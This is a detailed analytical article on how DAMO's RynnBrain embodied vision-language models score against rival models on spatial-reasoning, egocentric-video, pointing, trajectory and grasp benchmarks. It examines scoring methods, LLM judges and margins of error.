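The smaller models score almost the same on ERQA. RynnBrain-8B leads Cosmos-Reason2-8B by 0.8 points, which is about three questions out of 400 and well inside the margin of error. It leads its base model by eight questions, so DAMO's training on nearly 20 million samples barely changed this score, though it added 21 points on MindCube.

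Step-by-step reasoning does raise scores on this test. Google's researchers tested five general models twice, the second time with an instruction to reason step by step before answering. All five improved, by between 3 points (GPT-4o mini) and 10 points (Claude 3.5 Sonnet). Gemini 2.0 Pro Experimental went from 48.3 to 54.8. Letting one model reason at length while making another answer at once can therefore create a larger gap on this test than any in the 8B column.

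*RoboSpatial* (Song, Blukis and colleagues, 2024) focuses more on placing objects and has three kinds of questions. "Configuration" questions ask where one object is relative to another, such as whether the mug is to the left of the laptop. "Compatibility" questions ask whether an object would fit somewhere, such as a chair in front of the table. Both kinds have yes-or-no answers. "Context" questions require the model to point to a free spot in the image, such as a place on the table for a plate. The answer is correct only if the point falls inside a marked region.

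Perspective makes these questions harder than they look. "In front of the car" can mean between the camera and the car, or ahead of the car's bonnet, whichever way the car points. The automatic questions specify which is meant, while the hand-written ones leave this unstated, as people do when they talk.

RoboSpatial also has two sets of questions. RoboSpatial-Home has 350 hand-written questions about scenes that the researchers photographed with an iPhone, and RoboSpatial-Val has 6,000 that software generated from 3D scans. DAMO lists its results only under "RoboSpatial", so it is unclear which set it used. The margin of error would be about 5 points on the first set and about 1 on the second, so RynnBrain-8B's 14-point lead over Cosmos-Reason2-8B exceeds it on either. Researchers at NVIDIA, which makes Cosmos-Reason2, helped create the benchmark.

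An average score can hide large differences between the three kinds of question. In the Home set, GPT-4o correctly answered 77% of the configuration questions, 58% of the compatibility questions, and only 6% of the context questions. The first two kinds are yes/no questions, so guessing gets about half of them right. Context questions ask the model to mark a free spot in a photograph, and a random point is nearly always wrong. If the three kinds count equally, a model that got every context question wrong could score at most 67%. RynnBrain-8B scored 73.1%, so it must have answered at least about 19% of the context questions correctly. Cosmos-Reason2-8B could have scored its 59.0% without getting any of them right.

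Song and colleagues also checked whether a higher score leads to better robot performance, which few of these benchmarks' makers have done. They trained existing models on RoboSpatial's data, then used them to direct a real arm picking up and placing objects on a table. LLaVA-NeXT's score on the Val set rose from 30% to 61%, and its success rate with the arm rose from 24% to 53%. RoboPoint made a similar gain on the Val set, from 39% to 71%, but its success rate with the arm rose only from 45% to 46%. The researchers note that an error of two pixels in the image can put the gripper 5 to 10 centimetres off. RynnBrain's 14-point lead on RoboSpatial is therefore a reason to expect better placement, but not a very strong one.

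### How the order changes among larger models

RynnBrain-8B does not clearly lose to any model in its size group on any of the five tests. RynnBrain-30B-A3B is clearly behind Gemini 3 Pro on three of them, and on ERQA it is also well behind Claude Sonnet 4.5. An asterisk marks the scores that DAMO measured by running the rival models.

| Benchmark | RynnBrain-30B-A3B | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B |
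|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 74.5 | 48.8* | 46.6* | 42.5* | 65.8 |
| MMSI-Bench | 39.5 | 49.2 | 38.2* | 28.9* | 21.1 |
| ERQA | 46.3 | 70.5 | 45.3* | 60.0 | 43.0 |
| RoboSpatial | 70.0 | 56.0* | 54.7* | 40.9* | 55.4 |
| MindCube | 63.4 | 70.8 | 61.7 | 58.3 | 39.0* |

RynnBrain is almost 26 points ahead of Gemini 3 Pro on VSI-Bench and 24 points behind it on ERQA. Corrected for random guessing among four options per question, the ERQA scores are about 61% for Gemini 3 Pro and 28% for RynnBrain.

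RynnBrain seems to be better at measuring space, and Gemini 3 Pro at reasoning about it. RynnBrain-2B scored 70.5 on VSI-Bench, within a point of the 8B version and 22 points above Gemini 3 Pro. The 2B model has much less general ability than either, so its skill must come from specific training, and DAMO's training included more than a million questions about distances, heights and positions. On ERQA that training did little, while step-by-step reasoning helped every model Google tried. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) also reports gains from more thinking time. But when Jihan Yang and colleagues tried three popular ways of making a model reason in words on VSI-Bench, none of them helped on average.

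Other results fit less well. RoboSpatial's answers are all yes/no or point locations, with no measurements, and RynnBrain leads there by 14 points. VSI-Bench tests more than measuring, since 2,490 of its 5,130 questions are multiple choice. On MMSI-Bench, where Gemini 3 Pro is ahead, Sihan Yang and colleagues found that a prompt to think step by step helped only one of the four models they tried. However, those were older models following an instruction, and a model trained to reason at length may behave differently.

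GPT-5.2's results also fit this interpretation poorly. As a strong general model, it should share Gemini 3 Pro's advantage on the reasoning tests, but it trails RynnBrain on all five, three times by less than 2 points. Its 45.3 on ERQA is below the 47.0 that Google measured for the much older GPT-4o in February 2025. It is more likely that something about DAMO's run lowered GPT-5.2's scores, perhaps a limit on how long it could reason, than that OpenAI's models got worse at this.

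That suspicion matters because Gemini 3 Pro beats RynnBrain on exactly the three tests for which DAMO took Google's score from elsewhere (MMSI-Bench, ERQA and MindCube) and loses on the two for which DAMO ran the model itself (VSI-Bench and RoboSpatial). What looks like a difference between measuring and reasoning could therefore be a difference in who ran the tests. With only five tests, the match could be a coincidence, and nothing suggests that DAMO intended it, but we can't tell from the table alone which explanation is right.

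The choice of settings probably doesn't fully explain the 26-point difference, at least on VSI-Bench. Jihan Yang and colleagues tried several settings on the 400-question subset with an earlier Google model, Gemini 1.5 Pro. Putting the question before the video lowered its score by 2.5 points, and showing the video twice raised it by 2.1. Still, Gemini 1.5 Pro's normal score on that subset was 48.8, the same as DAMO's figure for Gemini 3 Pro on the full test. Either Google's models barely improved at this skill over two generations, or DAMO's run understates the newer model's ability.

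Another possible explanation is that RynnBrain does best on questions that resemble its training data. Software filled in templates to make RoboSpatial's larger set and most of VSI-Bench, and DAMO made much of its spatial training data the same way. People wrote MMSI-Bench's questions freely and labelled ERQA by hand. MindCube fits this explanation less well, because software generated its questions from people's notes on the images and Gemini 3 Pro still leads RynnBrain on it. But SenseNova-SI scores 85.7 on MindCube, well above Gemini 3 Pro's 70.8, so an 8B model can overcome this part of Google's advantage with training.

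The advantage on MMSI-Bench didn't last either. Li and colleagues reported in July 2026 that the largest RynnBrain 1.1, with 122 billion parameters, beat every model they tested on both VSI-Bench and MMSI-Bench. This model is much larger and uses a newer base, so the improvement could have come from DAMO's spatial training or from the better starting point.

The five tests support only the conclusion that RynnBrain's spatial training helped a lot on some kinds of question and hardly at all on those in ERQA. Testing whether the difference depends on measurement would require VSI-Bench scores for each of its eight question types, with RynnBrain and Gemini 3 Pro run under the same settings. If RynnBrain's lead were large on distances, sizes and areas but small on directions and routes, that would indicate that its advantage is in measuring.

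## Questions about events in first-person and robot video

Four of the benchmarks that DAMO took from other groups contain questions about events: what someone did and why, where they left something, what a label said, or whether a robot has a firm grip. RynnBrain-8B beats Cosmos-Reason2-8B by 17 and 19 points on two of them. It scores below Cosmos-Reason2 on QAEgo4D and well below its own base model, Qwen3-VL-8B, on EgoTextVQA.

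| Benchmark | Form of answer | RynnBrain-2B | RynnBrain-8B | Cosmos-Reason2-8B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EgoTaskQA | Choice of five | 73.9 | 72.5 | 55.7 | 57.8 |
| Open-X VQA | Choice of five | 71.0 | 74.0 | 55.0 | 59.8 |
| QAEgo4D | Free text | 43.9 | 43.9 | 46.9 | 44.0 |
| EgoTextVQA (indoor) | Free text | 27.7 | 31.6 | 26.5 | 38.9 |

Both large leads are on multiple-choice tests. In the other two tests, the model writes an answer in its own words, and another language model grades it.

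### Finding a few seconds in a long recording

*Ego4D* (2021) describes a collection of about 3,000 hours of first-person video. It uses the psychological term "episodic memory" for recalling particular experiences, such as what someone ate on a flight to France, as opposed to general knowledge, such as the capital of France. The model's task is to find the part of a recording that shows the answer to a question.

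The part of a video that answers a question is usually short. *Encode-Store-Retrieve* (2023) reports that videos in QAEgo4D, which uses Ego4D's footage, average eight minutes, while the stretch containing the answer averages 9.3 seconds, or about 2% of the recording. A model that receives only sampled frames can miss that stretch entirely, since 32 frames spread evenly over eight minutes are 15 seconds apart.

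Some questions also depend on the order of events. *Retrieval-Augmented Online Textual Memory for Episodic Memory Video Question Answering* (2026) lists questions about what happened before or after a given event as part of this kind of test. Order also matters for finding objects. If someone takes a pan from a cupboard, cooks with it and leaves it in the sink, finding the pan requires the latest frame that shows it, because earlier frames may show it in a place it has since left.

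### EgoTaskQA and Open-X VQA

EgoTaskQA tests understanding of cause and effect in household tasks: what an action changed, which earlier action made it possible, and what the person was trying to achieve. One possible question is what state a kettle would be in if the person had not switched it on. *Advancing Egocentric Video Question Answering with Multimodal Large Language Models* (Patel, Chitalia and Yang, 2025) lists the dataset as having 40,000 software-generated questions on 2,336 first-person videos. The videos average 37 seconds, so the test requires little long-term memory.

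DAMO gave the models five options per question and scored plain accuracy, so random guessing would score 20%. After the rough correction for guessing, RynnBrain-8B scores about 66%, compared with 45% for Cosmos-Reason2-8B and 47% for Qwen3-VL-8B. RynnBrain-2B scores slightly higher than the 8B version, which would be odd if the test mainly measured reasoning, so DAMO's use of EgoTaskQA material in training probably accounts for part of the gain over the base model.

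Open-X VQA comes from recordings of robots. *Robo2VLM* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2025) used 176,000 recordings of people remotely controlling real robots, taken from Open X-Embodiment, a collection to which 35 laboratories contributed. Besides images, such recordings usually contain the gripper's position, how far open it is, and sometimes the force on it. Software can therefore work out many answers without anyone labelling the images. For example, if the gripper has closed and stopped moving, and the sensor registers a force, the robot is probably holding something.

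The software used these readings to divide each recording into phases such as approach, contact and release, then picked still frames and filled in question templates. One template is about whether the grasp is stable, and another is about what the robot will do next. The model has to infer the event from a still image of one moment in it. Each question has five options, and in some cases the software replaced the correct answer with "none of the above" to detect guessing.

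The full collection has 684,710 questions. Chen and colleagues set aside 10,000 for testing and ran each model on 2,000 of them. The best model, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, scored 41%. People scored 97% on whether the robot could reach an object and 80% on its next action, but only 60% on the direction from the gripper to the object, possibly because a flat image shows too little depth.

RynnBrain-8B's 74.0% is therefore a high score, and its 19-point lead over Cosmos-Reason2-8B is far too large to be chance. But a model can improve quickly on this test by training on similar questions. Chen and colleagues trained LLaVA 1.6, an open vision-language model, on up to 50,000 of their Robo2VLM questions. Its accuracy rose from 29% to 80% on questions about whether an object was reachable, and from 48% to 68% on questions about whether the robot had completed its task. DAMO's training data included Robo2VLM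 questions, but NVIDIA's descriptions of Cosmos-Reason2 don't show whether its training data did.

### How a language model grades an answer

Free-form answers are harder to score than multiple-choice ones because a program can't easily check whether "you left it on the workbench" means the same as "on the table". Researchers therefore give a second language model the question, the reference answer and the model's answer, and have it judge whether the two answers match. This second model often gives a grade from 0 to 5 as well.

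The choice of judge can change the result. Patel and colleagues tested four models on a cleaned-up version of QAEgo4D and had both GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash grade the same answers. GPT-4o accepted 29% of the answers from Gemini 1.5 Pro and 30% of those from Qwen2-VL, an earlier relative of RynnBrain's base model. Gemini 1.5 Flash accepted 44% and 38%, which put Gemini 1.5 Pro six points ahead. The judges also had different instructions, which may explain some of the difference between their grades.

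A model judge can also agree with people fairly well. The supplement to *EgoTextVQA* (2025) compares GPT-4o mini, the benchmark's standard judge, with three human graders on 100 questions. The correlation was 0.80 for right-or-wrong verdicts and 0.87 for grades. GPT-4o mini was somewhat stricter, accepting 42% of Gemini 1.5 Pro's answers, compared with 47% for the human graders. The supplement recommends always using the same version of GPT-4o mini and the same instructions so that scores stay comparable.

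Dang and colleagues don't name the judge for either QAEgo4D or EgoTextVQA, though they do name GPT-4o for some questions in DAMO's own benchmark. Their scores on these two tests are therefore hard to compare with results published elsewhere. Comparisons within their tables are safer, provided the same judge scored every model.

### QAEgo4D and the memory DAMO advertised

People wrote the questions for QAEgo4D, and the answers are a few words long. One asks where the camera wearer put the hand drill, and the answer is "at the ladder". Another asks whether they left the tap on. The test set has 1,854 questions on 166 videos. Researchers use it in both free-text and multiple-choice form, as *Exo2Ego* (2025) did. DAMO instructs a judge to grade each answer from 0 to 5, so it used the free-text form. Dang and colleagues don't explain how they turned the grades into a score out of 100. If they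 took a simple average, RynnBrain-8B's 43.9 is about 2.2 out of 5.

RynnBrain-8B loses to Cosmos-Reason2-8B only on the embodied benchmark closest to the long memory that DAMO advertised. It does no better there than its base model, and the 30B RynnBrain and its base model both score 47.3. NVIDIA's training of Cosmos-Reason2 raised the score by about 3 points.

Frame sampling is unlikely to explain the loss. DAMO sampled two frames a second, or 512 evenly spaced frames when a video was too long for that. An eight-minute video therefore gets about one frame a second, or nine or ten frames in a typical answer stretch. Patel and colleagues found that extra frames helped less once a model had more than 24 for the whole video. DAMO also limited each video to about 25 million pixels in total, which allows only 256 by 192 pixels per frame at 512 frames. Small objects would be hard to recognise at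 that size, but the same limit should have affected Cosmos-Reason2.

DAMO gives the judge's instructions for this test but not the instructions for the models, so it is unclear whether it asked the models for a phrase or a paragraph.

Grading is a better reason for caution, because Patel and colleagues' results suggest that a different judge could easily shift the two models' scores by different amounts. Cosmos-Reason2 leads by only 3 points in DAMO's table, and with 1,854 questions, each score has a margin of error of about 2 points. Its lead could disappear in a second run with another judge.

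It's also doubtful how much the score reflects memory. When Patel and colleagues removed the seconds containing the answer from the videos, Gemini 1.5 Pro's score fell only from 44% to 43% under the Gemini judge. When they showed it only those seconds, its score rose to 63%. The model evidently answered many questions from the general setting, as someone might guess that a fridge was in the kitchen, and often failed to use the relevant seconds when it had the full video. A small lead on such a test is therefore weak evidence of better memory.

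The same experiments may explain why DAMO's training had no effect here, even though it included QAEgo4D material. Training Qwen2-VL directly on the benchmark's training questions raised its multiple-choice score by 15 points, but raised its free-text score by less than 2 points under either judge.

QAEgo4D provides no evidence that DAMO's training improved recall, so it doesn't support the memory advertised for RynnBrain. However, QAEgo4D accepts only answers in words, so it can't measure RynnBrain's particular skill of marking a place in an earlier frame.

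### EgoTextVQA and the lead of the base model

The questions in EgoTextVQA are about text in the camera's view, such as labels, price displays, book titles and playing cards. The indoor part, which DAMO used, has 2,216 questions on 813 videos of up to three minutes. The footage comes from EgoSchema, another benchmark built on Ego4D. GPT-4o drafted the questions, then people deleted most of them and corrected many of the rest (Zhou, Xiao and colleagues, *EgoTextVQA*, 2025).

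The questions resemble requests for help. One asks what to use to clean up spills on the countertop, and the answer is the brand of dish soap visible in the video. Another asks which card the opponent played before the camera wearer put down the red 9. Each question has a timestamp, and the model may use only the video up to that point.

The test is also hard for people, who answered 28% of a sample correctly. The text is often blurred or half hidden, and *Reinforcing Egocentric Spatial Perception in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the evidence often appears at one particular moment. On a separate set of 100 questions, people's accuracy rose from 26% to 36% when they saw the three frames GPT-4o had used to write each question.

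The accuracy in the table is the share of answers that the judge accepts. DAMO also reports the average grade from 0 to 5, which puts the models in the same order: 2.64 for Qwen3-VL-8B, 2.28 for RynnBrain-8B and 1.96 for Cosmos-Reason2-8B. RynnBrain's 7-point drop from its base model is well outside the margin of error of about 2 points, and the drop at 30B is similar. NVIDIA's training lowered the score by 12 points.

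RynnBrain's drop is surprising because the model was trained so much on reading text, partly with Ego4D footage. However, the training clips were only 3 to 15 seconds long, and DAMO had selected them because they contained text. Most of the training questions followed templates, such as reading a given piece of text or saying when it appears. The benchmark requires a model to find the relevant text in a much longer video and work out what the person needs. This mismatch could explain why the training didn't help, but it is less obvious why the training would lower the score.

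The small frames probably lowered every model's score. In tests on EgoTextVQA's outdoor videos, doubling the number of frames raised Qwen2-VL's accuracy by about 1 point, while letting it process the frames at their original resolution raised it by 6. Under DAMO's pixel limit, a question at the end of a three-minute video comes with 360 frames, each with less than a third of the pixels of a 640-by-360 original. However, DAMO itself ran Qwen3-VL-8B on this test. If it used the same settings for both models, small frames can't explain why only RynnBrain did badly, unless RynnBrain is more sensitive to them.

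The wording of the answers is a more promising explanation. For this test, DAMO asks for an answer "as detailed as possible", while much of RynnBrain's training rewarded short ones. In one of DAMO's examples, RynnBrain is asked which brand of sponge to use and answers only "vileda". A longer answer can mention several possibilities, and a judge may accept it if one of them is right. In an example from the supplement to *EgoTextVQA*, the correct book was "Living earth", and the judge accepted "Living earth/the book of nature". But the same judge rejected a long answer that said a rule sheet was on the table when another player was holding it.

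RynnBrain's other scores also suggest that it can still read text and follow events in such videos. DocVQA and InfoVQA test reading in still images, and DAMO asked for a word or phrase as the answer. RynnBrain-8B scores within half a point of its base model on both. The two models tie on EgoSchema, the source of EgoTextVQA's indoor footage, when they only have to pick an option. RynnBrain scores lower than its base model when it must write a full answer about text in a video.

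The best-supported explanation for the 8B model is therefore its answer style and how the judge treats it. The support is indirect, and it is weaker for the 30B model, which also scored almost 4 points below its base model on EgoSchema and so may actually be worse at understanding video. A fairer comparison would ask both models for a short phrase and have people grade a sample of the answers. If Qwen3-VL still led by 7 points, the wording of the answers could not be the main reason.

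### Scores among larger models

DAMO ran all the rival models in this comparison itself.

| Benchmark | RynnBrain-30B-A3B | Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EgoTaskQA | 78.9 | 64.2 | 59.6 | 68.4 | 50.9 |
| Open-X VQA | 83.4 | 76.8 | 43.6 | 56.0 | 41.9 |
| QAEgo4D | 47.3 | 47.3 | 46.8 | 42.1 | 35.0 |
| EgoTextVQA (indoor) | 34.6 | 41.3 | 49.6 | 45.5 | 36.6 |

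All three closed models beat RynnBrain on EgoTextVQA, with GPT-5.2 ahead by 15 points. The benchmark's questions often depend on outside knowledge, such as which book title suggests a book about plants, and large general models tend to have more of it.

On Open-X VQA, RynnBrain leads GPT-5.2 by 40 points, but DAMO's training accounts for less than 7 of those, because Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B was already 33 points ahead. DAMO told the models to answer with only an option's letter, which may have held some of them back. When Chen and colleagues had Qwen2.5-VL-7B reason step by step first, its overall score rose from 31% to 35%, and its accuracy on whether an object was reachable rose from 56% to 90%. But Qwen3-VL did very well without reasoning first, so the instruction is unlikely to explain most of the gap.

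The QAEgo4D scores are the least convincing as a measure of memory. RynnBrain-2B scores 43.9 to Gemini 3 Pro's 42.1, but on VideoMME, a multiple-choice test of general video understanding, it scores only 61.4 to Gemini 3 Pro's 88.6. RynnBrain-2B could have learned to phrase its answers like QAEgo4D's short reference answers, which would help it with a strict judge even if it retained less of the video than Gemini 3 Pro.

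## Tests of pointing, tracing a path and placing a gripper

The nine benchmarks covered so far mostly require answers in words, numbers or option letters. The other five that DAMO took from outside groups accept only positions in an image, given as a point, a path or the four corners of a gripper. RynnBrain-8B scores better than Cosmos-Reason2-8B on all five, by 26 points on RefSpatial-Bench, about 8 on two others and very little on the remaining two.

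| Benchmark | Form of answer | RynnBrain-2B | RynnBrain-8B | Cosmos-Reason2-8B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RefSpatial-Bench | A point on an object or a free spot | 52.7 | 59.2 | 33.1 | 53.4 |
| ShareRobot-Affordance | A point where the robot should act | 43.3 | 44.7 | 37.1 | 37.0 |
| ShareRobot-Trajectory (error, lower is better) | A list of points | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| Cornell-Grasp | Four corners of a gripper | 20.9 | 26.6 | 18.1 | 21.2 |
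| VMRD-Grasp | Four corners of a gripper | 13.0 | 14.1 | 13.7 | 7.1 |

DAMO itself ran Cosmos-Reason2 on all five tests. Dang and colleagues publish the instructions they gave the models but no scoring rule for any of these tests, so some of the numbers are hard to interpret.

### From a point in an image to a position in the room

The software that moves a robot arm needs a target in metres, which a plan in words doesn't contain. *RoboBrain* (2025), a paper on an earlier robot "brain", gives the example step "approach and grasp the teapot". For this step, the software needs the location of a part of the teapot that a gripper can hold and a path to that part.

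A point in the image gives a direction from the camera, and a depth sensor gives the distance. In a simple camera model, the sideways position of the target is

$$X = \frac{(u-c)\,Z}{f}$$

Here u is the point's pixel column, c is the image's centre column, Z is the measured distance ahead, and f is the focal length in pixels. The vertical position follows in the same way from the pixel row. If f is 600, a 10-pixel error puts the gripper 1.7 centimetres off at a distance of one metre. A small error at the edge of an object can put the gripper further off, because the sensor may then measure the distance to the table or wall behind it.

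Models that answer spatial questions well in words can still point badly. In July 2026, Li and colleagues split the RoboSpatial scores into yes/no questions and questions that require pointing to a free spot. RynnBrain-8B scored 80.0 on the yes/no questions and 60.1 on pointing, while Cosmos-Reason2-8B scored 76.3 and 24.6. Most of RynnBrain's 14-point overall lead over Cosmos-Reason2 therefore came from pointing. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 similarly scored 79.3 on yes/no questions but only 31.1 on pointing.

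The gap is even wider for SenseNova-SI1.5, which scored 92.1 on MindCube, a multiple-choice test, and 8.6 on RefSpatial-Bench. It is from the same family as the model that beat RynnBrain on MindCube. DAMO ran the RefSpatial-Bench test itself, and an unfamiliar answer format may have lowered the score.

### RefSpatial-Bench: pointing to what a description picks out

*RoboRefer* (Zhou, An and colleagues, 2025) introduced RefSpatial-Bench and a model for the task, also called RoboRefer. Each tested model receives one photograph of a cluttered real scene and a description of a place in it, and outputs a point. Half of the 200 photographs test finding an object and half test finding free space. People outlined the correct region in each photograph, and the score is the average share of predicted points that fall inside it.

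One question asks for the pillow closest to the right nightstand. The model has to find the two nightstands, choose the right one and compare the pillows' distances from it. Free-space descriptions can combine more conditions, for example that the spot is between the pen holder and the keyboard and lines up with the logo on a cup. More than 70% of the questions need several steps like these, and some need five.

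Zhou and colleagues chose points over boxes because a point converts directly to a 3D position when its depth is known, and it can mark the visible part of a half-hidden object. A box around the same object often includes whatever is in front of it.

The general models in the test scored much lower on free space than on objects. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 47% on objects and 24% on free space, and Molmo-72B, an open vision-language model, scored 46% and 15%. Gemini handled colours and positions in the flat image well but did poorly on relations in depth, such as which object is the second farthest away. The 2B RoboRefer, trained on such problems, scored 52% and 54%. RoboRefer also takes depth as a separate input, and a version without it scored 13 points lower overall.

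Dang and colleagues give one score for the whole test, so it's unclear whether RynnBrain is better at objects or at free space. They also don't explain how they combined the results. If each of the 200 images counted equally and was scored as right or wrong, every score would be a multiple of 0.5, and 59.2 isn't. They may have given partial credit when a model marked several points, or weighted the two halves differently.

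The margin of error on 200 images is about 7 points, and RynnBrain-8B's 26-point lead over Cosmos-Reason2-8B is well outside it. But only about 6 of those points come from RynnBrain improving on Qwen3-VL-8B, the base model both companies used. The other 20 come from Cosmos-Reason2 scoring far below that base model. RynnBrain's 6-point gain amounts to roughly 12 images and could be luck, even though DAMO's training data included the RefSpatial collection published with the test.

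NVIDIA's training may have weakened Cosmos-Reason2's pointing, or DAMO's scoring program may have misread some of its answers. DAMO asked for points in JSON, a structured text format, on RefSpatial-Bench and as a plain list of coordinates on RoboSpatial. Cosmos-Reason2 pointed badly on both, so misreading one format is unlikely to fully explain the poor results. The larger Cosmos-Reason2-32B scored 45.5 on RefSpatial-Bench in DAMO's July tests, still below the 8B base model's score.

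DAMO later published a score for Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 on RefSpatial-Bench too. Li and colleagues list it as 48.5, without the asterisk that marks DAMO's own runs. RynnBrain-8B scored almost 11 points higher, slightly more than chance would explain if the scoring was the same. The July tables also include Thinker-4B, which is half the size of RynnBrain-8B and scored 61.0.

There is some evidence that these scores matter for real robots. In one of their tasks, Zhou and colleagues asked a robot to find the mug nearest the camera, pick up the hamburger closest to that mug and put it down facing a teddy bear. RoboRefer succeeded in 80% of trials. OpenVLA, which outputs motor commands directly, never succeeded. Neither did RoboPoint, which outputs points like RoboRefer but scored only 23% and 9% on the two halves of RefSpatial-Bench. This was one task with three systems, so it is weak evidence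 of how much a gain of 6 points matters.

### ShareRobot-Affordance: where to take hold

The two ShareRobot tests come from a collection of robot recordings that *RoboBrain* introduced. The researchers selected recordings with high resolution, an accurate description, a successful outcome, a visible part to act on and a clear movement. The whole collection has 51,403 examples from 23 existing datasets, covering 12 types of robot and 107 basic tasks, but Dang and colleagues don't give the number of examples in the tests.

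In the affordance test, DAMO gave the model an image and a question about where the robot should act, and asked for the answer as the coordinates of a point.

The ShareRobot-Affordance score could be the share of points inside the correct region, or it could give credit for being close. The first seems more likely, because the models up to 8B score between 11 and 45, which would be surprisingly low if near misses received most of the credit. On DAMO's own affordance test, which rewards closeness, the same models score between 73 and 91.

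RynnBrain-8B leads both Cosmos-Reason2-8B and Qwen3-VL-8B by almost 8 points. NVIDIA's training of Cosmos-Reason2-8B barely changed the score of its base model, Qwen3-VL-8B, so RynnBrain's lead here does come from what DAMO added, which included ShareRobot data.

The larger model's score fell, though, from 47.2 for Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B before DAMO's training to 43.2 for RynnBrain-30B-A3B after it. All three RynnBrain sizes score within 1.5 points of each other, which suggests that DAMO's data taught them much the same way of choosing a point, regardless of the base model's earlier ability. That would explain why the training helped a weaker base model but not the 30B one.

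### ShareRobot-Trajectory: measuring the error of a path

For the trajectory test, the model gets an image and an instruction and returns a list of points for the movement to follow. The measure is almost certainly the discrete Fréchet distance, since Dang and colleagues cite *RoboBrain* for it when they describe how they score paths in their own benchmark.

The usual picture is a person and a dog on a lead. Each walks along one path, from point to point, and may pause but never turn back. The discrete Fréchet distance is the shortest lead that lets both reach the end. For a predicted path of points p₁ to p_M and a correct path g₁ to g_N, a program works it out from the start of the paths onwards:

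$$c(i,j)=\max\Big(\lVert p_i-g_j\rVert,\ \min\{c(i-1,j),\ c(i,j-1),\ c(i-1,j-1)\}\Big)$$

The double bars mean the straight-line distance between two points, and c(i, j) is the shortest lead that lets the person reach point i and the dog reach point j. The calculation starts with c(1, 1), the distance between the two starting points, and leaves out any earlier step that doesn't exist. The answer is c(M, N).

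Suppose a robot has to lift a cup over a box. Coordinates run from 0 to 1 in each direction, starting from the top left. The correct path rises in the middle, while the predicted path goes straight across. The distances between the points on the two paths are as follows.

| | Correct 1 (0.2, 0.6) | Correct 2 (0.5, 0.3) | Correct 3 (0.8, 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted 1 (0.2, 0.5) | 0.10 | 0.36 | 0.61 |
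| Predicted 2 (0.5, 0.5) | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| Predicted 3 (0.8, 0.5) | 0.61 | 0.36 | 0.10 |

At the start, c(1, 1) is 0.10. If both walkers then move to their second points, they need a lead of 0.20, so c(2, 2) is 0.20. The third points are only 0.10 apart, but the walkers still needed a lead of 0.20 to get there, so c(3, 3) is also 0.20. Pausing either walker would require a longer lead, so the Fréchet distance is 0.20.

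If the model had listed the same three points in reverse order, the distance would be 0.61, because the two walkers would start at opposite ends. A measure based only on how close the two sets of points are would not detect this mistake.

The predicted path in this example would push the cup into the box, yet its error of 0.20 is lower than the average error of any model in DAMO's February tables. The models' scores only make sense on a scale like the one used here, where the image's width and height each count as 1. RynnBrain-8B's 0.35 is then equivalent to a sideways error of 224 pixels in an image 640 pixels wide. With the camera from the earlier example, that is about 37 centimetres at a distance of one metre. This is the error at the worst part of the path, which a robot following the path would pass through.

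A model could reach this level without looking at the image. If it always gave the centre of the image as its whole path, its error would be the distance from the centre to the farthest point of the correct path. That distance is 0.35 or less for any path that stays inside a central circle covering 38% of the image.

The 0.01 difference between RynnBrain-8B and Cosmos-Reason2-8B means very little. RynnBrain-2B did slightly better than either. DAMO also used random sampling on the ShareRobot tests because it found that this could raise scores, so a second run would give slightly different answers.

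The number of points in an answer can matter more than that. Suppose the correct path is a straight line marked by points at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and the model gives only the two ends. The line is exactly right, but the discrete distance is 0.3 because the middle point is that far from either end. In its own benchmark, DAMO avoids this by first placing 15 evenly spaced points along each path. Dang and colleagues don't say whether they did the same for ShareRobot, and their instruction for that test doesn't specify how many points to give.

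### Cornell-Grasp and VMRD-Grasp: placing a gripper

Seen from above, a two-fingered gripper covers a rectangle in the image. The rectangle's centre is where the gripper should go, its angle is the direction in which the fingers close, and its length in that direction is how far they open. In both grasp tests, DAMO gives the model a photograph and asks for the rectangle's four corners. One of them, VMRD-Grasp, has scenes with overlapping objects. Dang and colleagues do not report how many test images either one has.

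Intersection over union (IoU) measures how well a predicted rectangle A matches a correct rectangle B:

$$\mathrm{IoU}(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

IoU is the area the two rectangles share divided by the total area they cover. It is 1 when they match perfectly and 0 when they don't overlap.

In grasping research, a prediction usually counts as correct if its IoU with a marked grasp is above 25% and its angle is within 30 degrees of that grasp's. The angle condition is necessary because a prediction can overlap the marked grasp well and still have the wrong orientation. If a rectangle of 40 by 30 pixels is turned 90 degrees around its centre, its IoU with the original is still 60%, but the fingers would close along the object instead of across it.

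It is unclear whether DAMO used this test. DAMO probably measured overlap in some way, because four corners are enough to run the test and Li and colleagues later criticised using IoU to compare a grasp with a single reference rectangle. The threshold and angle condition are unknown, so comparing these scores with published results for specialised grasping systems is risky.

On Cornell-Grasp, RynnBrain-8B leads Cosmos-Reason2-8B by 8.5 points and Qwen3-VL-8B by 5.4. If the scores are shares of correct grasps and the models' errors are independent, a test would need about 180 images to distinguish the first lead from chance and about 480 for the second. On VMRD-Grasp, RynnBrain-8B leads Cosmos-Reason2-8B by 0.4 points, which would require about 58,000 images. Dang and colleagues nevertheless describe RynnBrain-8B's grasp scores as "significantly exceeding other 8B-scale models". That is fair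 for the three specialised Chinese models, which score between 0 and 3 on both tests, probably because they couldn't produce the required answer format.

RynnBrain's gains over its base model are small for the amount of training. DAMO used more than a million grasp examples from 945,000 images, and the score rose by 5 points on Cornell-Grasp and 7 on VMRD-Grasp. NVIDIA's training raised the VMRD-Grasp score by almost the same amount but lowered the Cornell-Grasp score by 3 points.

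DAMO's later explanation is that the rectangle was a poor target. Most objects allow many good grasps, but DAMO had trained the model on only the highest-scoring one for each object. Li and colleagues point out that the size of a correct rectangle also depends on the gripper and the habits of whoever labelled the dataset. A model that learned one dataset's rectangles could therefore choose the right spot in another dataset and still fail.

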